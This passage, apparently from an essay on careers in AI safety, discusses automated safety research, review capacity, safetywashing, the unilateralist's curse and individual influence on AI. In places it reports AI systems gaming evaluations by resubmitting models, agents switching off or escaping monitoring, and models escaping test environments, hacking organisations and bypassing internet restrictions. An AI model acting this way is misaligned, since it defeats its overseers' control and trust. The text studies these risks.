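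OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6, so this weakness may not last. But Astra also graded the papers and may have favoured its own. No people took the same test, so the results don't show how often a human team would have met every condition.

Choosing what to study is harder to measure. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, then ran almost all of them. Other AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. Each agent had also ranked its own proposals, but Kanke found no evidence that its top-ranked proposal was better than the one it had written first. He also cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas.

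In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested how much human direction helps an AI agent write difficult but fair tests for other agents. When the agent worked alone, its test was far too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. The researchers then asked for a test of whether an AI can tell if a scientist's reply answers a reviewer's criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 on the version written with one sentence of direction and 66 on the version written with detailed instructions and a selection of sources. On a test of avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the same change in direction lowered the score only from 91 to 84.

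Li and colleagues ran their agent unaided only once, and they expect people's advantage to shrink as models improve. Human direction probably helped in their study but not in Chen's because Li's agent had to decide what to measure, while Chen's automated researchers started with tests that people had chosen.

### Who checks the work?

If AI makes research easier to produce, people may have to spend more of their time checking it. Software companies already have this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, ten months later, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many code changes as before. He, Agarwal and colleagues prefer a more cautious estimate, that AI had raised each developer's output by about 46%.

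The number of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so the company may have been right to review less. But that measure doesn't include faults nobody has noticed yet. A software company can also usually fix a mistake after release, whereas a mistaken belief that a very capable AI system is safe could lead to a catastrophe before anyone corrects it.

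*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that mistakes in automated safety research will be especially hard to catch. Developers train AI partly to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake. If ten independent studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could still be 10%.

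AI can do some of the checking. In Chen's study, another copy of Claude looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases where an automated researcher resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. But Chen and colleagues warn that their automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged that 82% of the points only the AI reviewers raised were correct. But three AI reviewers together matched only about half of the human reviewers' specific criticisms. So for now, a person who can find mistakes in research adds something that AI reviewers don't, though these scientists had far more expertise than a newcomer would.

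### What employers expect

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with good research judgement who could direct AI systems. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, but most expected people who could start new programmes to become more valuable within two years.

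One reason was that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while junior engineers often accept it. The evidence from the company in He and colleagues' study is less clear. AI raised output there by 27% among the most junior engineers and by 42% among senior engineers, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study counted code changes, so it doesn't show who was accepting bad designs.

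The interviews are weak evidence about the future. MATS chose the organisations, reported general impressions without numbers, and spoke to few people in governance. In its previous round, published in 2024 as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, interviewees' predictions about future needs didn't consistently agree. When a reader asked how well that report had held up, MATS said it hadn't specifically checked. Another reader thought that asking existing organisations how many founders of new research programmes they need was like asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

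Even if the forecast is right, newcomers could struggle to develop research judgement. People usually learn it by doing junior work under someone experienced, and mentors are already scarce. If employers stop hiring juniors because AI is cheaper, fewer people will get the experience that employers want.

### Why a year of work now may count for more

Automation can make a year of work worth more if someone does it earlier. By the logarithmic rule alone, the year is worth the same whenever someone does it, provided the work is finished in time. But if AI will be able to run a certain set of experiments in 2029 for a few hundred dollars, a person who spends 2027 running them gives other people the results up to two years early, while spending 2029 on them adds almost nothing.

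Early work can also influence what automated researchers do. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over experiments before it takes over the theory and judgement needed to decide what they should measure. He therefore thinks deciding what to measure is becoming more important. In Chen's study, a single set of tests guided about 150 attempts to fix each fault, so a flaw in the tests could have misdirected all of them. The volunteer who wrote a test of whether agents switch off their monitoring could now leave most of the code to AI, but someone would still have to decide whether the test measured the right thing.

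People may also need to check the earliest automated researchers most carefully. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps establish whether the next is safe, so if people wrongly trust an early generation, its mistakes could affect every later one.

AI may also automate safety research later than capabilities research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that training on problems with checkable answers may improve AI more at capabilities research than at safety research. AI could then go through a period of rapidly making itself more capable while safety research still depends heavily on people. Anyone already able to do safety research would be especially useful during that period.

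### Start now or train first?

Suppose a newcomer could either start work in January 2027 and do half as much each year as a trained researcher, or train for two years first and then do as much as one. The table shows how many years' worth of a trained researcher's work she would finish in each case before AI could do all such work.

| When AI can do all her work | If she starts now | If she trains first |
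|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 2030 | 2 | 2 |
| End of 2040 | 7 | 12 |

If she thinks 2028 and 2040 are equally likely, she would finish an average of 4 years' worth of work by starting now and 6 by training first. But if dangerous AI arrives at the same time as automation, each year of work counts for more in the 2028 case under the logarithmic rule. Starting now is better if it counts more than five times as much. The middle answers in the 2015 Future of Humanity Institute report imply a factor of 15, though they compared much longer periods and respondents disagreed widely.

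The table also leaves out anything she would learn by working. If her output rose steadily to that of a trained researcher over her first four years, she would finish 13 years' worth of work by the end of 2040, one more than if she had trained first. Training first is therefore better when it teaches her much faster than a job would, or when she can't get useful work without it.

Automation in 2028 is a reason to start now only if AI replaces her completely. Suppose it takes over just the eight weeks of coding and experiments in each ten-week project, leaving her two weeks of work. Someone who had spent the two years learning to choose questions and check results could then do five years' worth of work in 2029. Someone who had only run experiments might have nothing to do. Two years spent learning to run experiments would be wasted too, so what she learns may matter more than whether she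 trains first.

Nobody knows which date is closer to the truth. In an investor document quoted by the blogger Zvi in *AI #193* (November 2026), Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about things that might happen, so this statement is weaker than a forecast. It also concerns AI research in general, which could speed up a great deal while people still had to choose and check much of the safety work.

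## Can a well-meant contribution make things worse?

The estimates of how much risk one researcher could remove assumed that safety research does some good. In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at only about 60%, and he holds that view loosely. He quotes Karnofsky, who expects that the more a person learns, the closer to 50/50 the odds that their work does more good than harm will look. Karnofsky still works on AI safety and calls it a great cause.

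### Making AI more useful

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want. But systems that do what people want are also easier to sell. If those sales attract investment that brings dangerous AI sooner, everyone has less time to prepare.

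Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that researchers can't get far with harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same components. He also thinks the work sped AI up very little, because safety researchers were a small part of the field, companies could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers, and somebody would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. If nobody had, he argues, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly. His "wild guess" is that his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

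One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users within two months, and the critic credited it with $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought the excitement came mostly from a convenient chat page and people discovering how good language models had already become. Their disagreement shrank when the critic explained that the $10 billion was out of a total of $200 to $500 billion a year. Christiano then guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, and Christiano attributed much less.

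Neither side had a clean test of how much RLHF mattered commercially. OpenAI had trained one model to imitate highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF, but it may have made other changes between the two. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, the critic suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and concluded that the method mattered a great deal commercially, but another reader thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

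We can convert this lost time into person-years of safety research. McAleese counted 1,100 people in the field in 2025, who together do about 21 person-years of work a week. If RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by half a week, it had to save the field about 10 person-years to be worthwhile. If it accounts for half of the critic's 8 to 16 weeks, it had to save between 85 and 170 person-years. These figures leave out what governments could have done with the extra time.

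Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still has effects, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit. Both are smaller if somebody else would have done the same work later. If RLHF would otherwise have been developed two years later, his work added only two years of its benefits and harms.

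According to Schmied, people now have the same worry about interpretability research and evaluations. Someone who understands why a model fails may be able to build a stronger one, and a difficult test gives developers a target. A common reply is that capabilities research has grown so much that a few safety researchers can't speed it up as much as they might have in 2018.

Safety methods that make AI less useful can also backfire. Suppose a cautious company improves its models by 10 units a year and a reckless one by 9. If the cautious company adopts a safety method that slows it by a fifth, it improves by 8 and the reckless company takes the lead. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that strong research without strong regulation could have this result. A law requiring both companies to use the method would slow them to 8 and 7.2, so the cautious one would stay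 ahead. This is another reason for people to work on advocacy as well as research.

### Training people who join the other side

Some people who train for safety research go into capabilities research instead. One defence of MATS starts with a hypothetical field of 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme trains another 1,000 people and half join each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500. The number of capabilities researchers for each safety researcher falls from ten to seven.

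The ratio leaves out the time lost. Suppose 10,000 capabilities researchers would take ten years to build dangerous AI, and that their progress is proportional to their number. With 10,500, it would take about 9.5 years. But 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 years of work in that time, compared with 10,000 without the programme. The programme would break even if only 91 of its 1,000 trainees, or one in 11, went into safety research.

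MATS alumni seem to do far better than that. Of the 72 who answered the program's 2024 survey, one worked on capabilities and about 56 on alignment. Even if all 85 or so who didn't answer had joined capabilities research, fewer than two alumni would work on capabilities for each one working on alignment.

But this counts every researcher equally. Critics argue that people who worry about very powerful AI took the idea seriously before most of their colleagues, which made them unusually good at building it. If each trainee who joins capabilities research contributes as much as ten ordinary researchers, the programme breaks even only if half its trainees go into safety research. A single trainee who founded a leading AI company could outweigh hundreds of others. That may be less likely now that so many people in AI take the idea seriously.

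The calculation also assumes that all safety research helps, and that the trainees in capabilities research wouldn't have gone there without the programme.

### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A researcher can also report progress that would have happened without any safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues investigated this using 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. In every row of the table, a higher test score means a safer model.

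| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safety rules | −31.4% |
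| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between the tests of general ability was 67.5%, so the first four safety tests in the table are hard to tell apart from tests of capability. Around half of the safety tests in the study had this problem. A company could train a larger model, get a better score on TruthfulQA and announce that it had made AI safer, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

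The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also rewards accuracy. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

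A high correlation suggests that larger models will probably improve on a property anyway, so a newcomer may achieve more by working on something else, even if the property is important. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a test is good, since a test that gave random scores would also have one.

More recent studies suggest that safety tests also disagree with each other. For *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. On the main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. R-Judge results had a 71% correlation with general knowledge when the researchers gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 16% when they counted just the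 safe ones.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes (less is better). It came last at recognising safe records on R-Judge. A weak model can do well on AgentHarm because it can't finish the harmful task.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests. Tests labeled as measuring the same ability mostly ranked models in a similar order, but those labeled as measuring the same safety property, such as refusal or bias, often didn't. So a good result on one safety test is weak evidence that a model would do well on another with the same label.

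A model that behaves better on every test may still be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't.

### False comfort

Weak research can do harm if it persuades someone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous fault, and a developer won't release a model if the chance of a fault is above 5%. Without a test, the developer releases none of them. Now someone publishes a test that the developer believes catches nine faults in ten. If it did, a model that passed would have about a 1% chance of a fault. In fact, the test catches only two in ten. The developer releases the 98 models that pass, and eight of them are dangerous.

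If the developer would have released all 100 models anyway, the same test helps, because it stops two of the ten dangerous ones. So whether a weak test helps depends on what its users would do without it and whether they know how weak it is. The volunteer whose test caught two new ways to escape monitoring could reduce the danger by listing the ways it misses.

Critics of RLHF think it may also create false comfort. According to *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, the method rewards a model for saying what people find convincing, even if it isn't true, so training could hide a fault without removing it. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that developers would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder fixes.

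Companies may also use safety research as publicity. One reader of Schmied's list thought this was the most serious danger on it, and accused Anthropic of recruiting idealistic young people for safety work that is little more than public relations. Ren and colleagues see similar pressure on researchers, who may describe capabilities research as safety research to win a grant.

Work that misleads nobody can still waste time. If 300 people each spend an hour on a paper that turns out to be useless, the field loses more time than the volunteer spent writing her test.

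### Publishing something dangerous

In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of important decisions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use this case in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) to show how well-meaning people can release information that others had all chosen to keep secret.

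Safety research can make things worse too, because a description of how an AI system's safeguards fail can help someone defeat them. Leaving out the details may not be enough. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that even a vague account of a technique can let others reproduce it.

Someone who finds a weakness in an AI system can reduce the risk of harm by choosing carefully when to publish it. Suppose developers need three months to fix the weakness, and attackers would find it on their own in a year. If the person who discovers it publishes at once, attackers can use it for three months. If she tells nobody, they can use it from the end of the year until developers notice. If she tells developers privately and publishes three months later, attackers never get to use it and other researchers still learn from it. This works only if developers can fix the problem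 and everyone who needs the fix installs it. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten people have each found the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

or about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It doesn't require anyone to be selfish or reckless. The group releases too much because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. The same thing happens at auctions, where, as Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes, the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

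Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share what they know before anyone acts, although in some cases sharing the information is itself the danger. Each person can also correct for the curse alone, by asking how good the idea would look if everyone else had considered it and decided against it, and acting only if it still seems worthwhile. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever she estimates that the benefits exceed the harms. If three others could also act, she should go ahead only if her estimate of the net benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

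Another remedy is for the ten people to vote. If at least six must agree, the chance that they release the dangerous result falls to about 1 in 7,000. If a vote is impractical, each person could ask one outside colleague and go ahead only if that colleague agrees. If every colleague also has an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance of a release falls to just under 10%. But neither safeguard helps much if everyone relies on the same flawed paper.

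Institutions sometimes provide a similar check. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The next year, they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California. In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help someone make biological weapons, and a group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for such dangers.

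The opposite error happens when one person can stop everyone else. If any of the ten can veto a useful release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that somebody blocks it is again 65%. Requiring everyone's approval therefore replaces one error with the other, while a majority vote protects against both.

Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Most people who had access to the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have voted against leaking them, but many people now admire Daniel Ellsberg for doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede history may not support their principle. They reply that people may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than the failures. They also suggest that a vote could include people outside the group, who might have wanted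 Ellsberg to go ahead. An employee deciding whether to warn the public about her own AI company has a similar problem, because the colleagues who know most about the danger may also have the most to lose.

### Allowing for harm in an estimate

Suppose a career in safety research would remove 10 microdooms if it helped. If it had a 40% chance of doing equally large harm, its expected value would be

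0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 microdooms

So a substantial chance of harm reduces the original 10 to 2. The table shows how this result changes with the chance or size of the harm.

| Chance of harm | Harm as large as the benefit | Three times as large | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 6 | −1 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 | −12 |
| 40% | 2 | −6 | −34 |

A contribution could do more harm than good if a mistake is hard to reverse. For example, nobody can take back a dangerous method once others have copied it. Schmied points out that campaigning can also turn people against the cause or produce bad regulation. Rules could help an authoritarian government by concentrating power, or help people misuse AI by spreading power. He also quotes Karnofsky, who thinks that even alignment research affects policy, because lawmakers respond to how solvable the problem looks.

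Nobody has measured the chance of harm any better than the benefit. But a contributor can often lower it. If a check would identify half of the harmful projects without rejecting any good ones, the expected value in the first example would rise from 2 to 4 microdooms. Before the volunteer released her test, she could ask:

- Does a model's score depend mainly on how capable it is? To find out, she would need results from many models. Wang and colleagues saw a strong negative correlation between two safety scores with seven models, and it disappeared with 18.
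- Could a model get a good score by giving the same answer every time, or by being too weak to do the task?
- What would a developer do differently after seeing the results, and would a pass make a risky release more likely?
- Would the test help someone build a more capable model, or get around the monitoring, more than it helps people prevent harm?
- Has anyone else chosen not to publish something similar, and if so, why?

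Asking these questions takes much less time than the 200 hours she spent on the test. It's better to ask someone who expects to dislike the project than a friend who already supports it, though she shouldn't treat a single objection as a veto.

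## Have individual choices changed the course of AI?

It is hard to tell whether one person changed history, because nobody can rerun it without them. An unexpected death comes close to that experiment, since economists can check whether a country or scientific field changed more than usual afterward. The best studies of this kind concern national leaders and eminent scientists, so they can only suggest what to look for in AI.

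### When a leader or a star scientist dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because an assassin may act when a country is already in trouble. They compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

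The variance of changes in growth was 31% higher around these deaths than at other times, and it would have been no higher if leaders made no difference. From this, Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make an economy about 16% larger after ten years. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years and found nothing unusual.

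The average change in economic growth after a leader's death was close to zero, because some countries did better under the next leader and others did worse. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards.

The effect came from autocrats, for whom the estimate rises to 2.1 points a year. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, though few democratic leaders died in office, so they could have missed a modest one. The effect was strongest among autocrats with no legislature or political party to restrain them. One person's choices therefore seem to matter most when few others can overrule them. In an AI company, that applies much more to a founder who controls the board than to a new researcher.

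*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied how the sudden deaths of 112 leading American life scientists affected their coauthors, who numbered 47 per star on average. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% relative to that of similar scientists whose star coauthors had lived, and it didn't recover. For each star, this added up to the output of about two to four average coauthors, in addition to the star's own lost work. Output fell most among coauthors who worked on ideas similar to the star's. The drop was no larger when the star had good connections to funders, which suggests that the coauthors had relied on the star's ideas rather than the star's influence.

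After a star scientist died, the star's field did better than the star's coauthors. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined 452 such deaths, some of them expected, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). Relative to similar fields, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11 of every 100 papers in the field, so for every 100 papers, the field lost about two and gained about eight. Overall, output rose by an estimated 5%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

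Many of the new papers came from scientists in other fields, who drew on different earlier work and wrote an unusually large share of highly cited papers. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star. So others could produce as much research as the star's circle had, but they took the field in a different direction. Azoulay and his coauthors warn against applying this result to fields where scientists work together differently.

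None of these studies measures the effect of an ordinary official or scientist. Stars made up only about 5% of the scientists in their fields, and the economists chose them partly because their careers are easier to trace. A death also removes someone whose ideas have already spread, so it doesn't show what would have happened if that person had never entered the field. For people in AI, there is no comparison group, so we can only ask, case by case, what would probably have happened otherwise.

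### Founding a safer company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they worried about Google controlling powerful AI. In 2021, Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety. Both groups wanted to make AI development safer, but they also increased the number of companies competing to build powerful AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the existence of a company like Anthropic can lower the overall risk from AI. Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its good practices to hire the same people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

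This is his own account, though. The blogger Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so other companies could get a false idea of how much candidates care about it.

The history of safety policies provides better evidence. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a similar policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit that November, and the research group that became METR had been promoting the idea. Anthropic may have led its rivals to publish their policies some months earlier, but they would probably have written them anyway.

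We have to weigh this against any time lost because competition from Anthropic sped up AI development. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly. Zvi's main objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If Anthropic's existence brought dangerous AI forward by three months, the safety field, which McAleese puts at 1,100 people, would lose about 275 person-years of work. The 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at Anthropic would need nearly seven years to do that much, and some of them would have worked on safety elsewhere.

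That calculation leaves out the company's influence on its rivals, which is the main benefit Amodei claims. It also uses a figure of three months, when the true figure could be zero or a year. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or helped it move faster. So the founders almost certainly changed which companies lead the field and how those companies talk about risk, but it is still unclear whether they lowered the risk.

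### Refusing to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI's exit papers required him to promise never to criticise the company. He refused, even though he risked losing equity he had already earned, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth.

In May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't take their equity and released most of them from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

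The terms might well have become public without Kokotajlo. OpenAI had given them to many departing employees, and Piper also obtained company documents. The two leaders of OpenAI's main safety team resigned that same week, so reporters were already paying attention. But people who had signed couldn't easily complain about the terms, because they had promised to stay silent. Kokotajlo's refusal probably brought the change forward by months, perhaps more.

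The change let former employees speak more freely. OpenAI kept training models, and nobody has shown that it slowed down. The benefit depends on what those employees did with their new freedom. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and proposals for slowing AI down.

The effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to judge. Within days, Amodei published his first essay calling for a slower pace. But he may already have been writing it, and he had signed a public letter on the same subject in July.

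### The July letter

That letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of AI companies (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures, Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He stresses that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

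OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, but neither promised to slow down in response. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who didn't know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he preferred a planned approach over panic in a crisis.

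John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If 60% of a company's staff are worried but each thinks only 5% are, most will keep quiet. A public list of signers can correct that mistake even if it changes nobody's opinion about AI.

Suppose the letter raised the chance of an international agreement by one percentage point, and the agreement would lower the risk of catastrophe by one point. Dividing the expected reduction equally among the 1,134 signatories gives each about 0.09 microdooms, which is a lot for a few minutes' work. But as with Parfit's rescuers, an equal share can exaggerate what one person added. The letter would have had almost the same effect with 1,133 names, unless the missing name belonged to someone as prominent as a chief scientist. The people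 who organised it and persuaded the first few hundred to sign were probably much harder to do without.

### Was it the letter or the hacking?

Several pauses followed the letter, but so did a series of security incidents. About a week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the letter, Altman said in an interview that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. According to Gold, Altman was already thinking about the escape.

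At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and in August it paused some of its riskier training. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the training run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

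The incidents explain these pauses better than the letter does. They gave each company a specific fault to fix, and the pauses affected the kinds of work where those faults had appeared. The letter hadn't asked any company to pause alone. It may still have made pausing easier, because managers knew many of their staff would support a pause.

Anthropic's delay later in the year is more likely to have been an effect of the letter. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

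But Amodei had signed the letter himself. His signature and the delay could both reflect what he already believed, in which case neither caused the other. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that by September he was publicly calling for a slower pace, with support from the heads of other AI companies. The letter may have helped make that position respectable, but the hacking was a warning that was harder to ignore.

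A second warning from staff came too late to have caused the delay. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the fears of more than two dozen sources. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Staff could have raised the same concerns privately before the filing.

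Politicians responded quickly to the warning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

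The letter asked for international work on pacing. In September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That is a small step in the direction the signatories wanted, but the government had just seen AI agents attack a company and had its own reasons to want the hotline.

### Do competition and governments set the course?

On the structural view, individuals matter little because competition determines what happens. A company that slows down loses customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. If its founders accept that loss, it no longer builds the most capable models, and its caution protects fewer people. Over time, the companies left at the frontier are those that kept up, whatever their staff would have preferred. Countries that fear each other are in the same position. If this is right, the same race would soon resume even if every executive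 were replaced with a more careful one.

The signatories of the July letter accepted much of this, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had already shown how strong that pressure can be. Its founders had left OpenAI over safety, but in February 2026 they gave up the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

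An earlier protest by employees also supports the structural view. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. In 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The protest changed which companies did the work, and changed Google's own policy for a few years, but it didn't stop the work.

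A company that slows down alone can delay a dangerous capability only until the next company develops it. Suppose four companies would develop the capability after 12, 13, 15 and 20 months. If only the first company delays, whether by six weeks or two years, the second still gets there in month 13, so the world gains one month. If all four delay by six weeks, the world gains six weeks.

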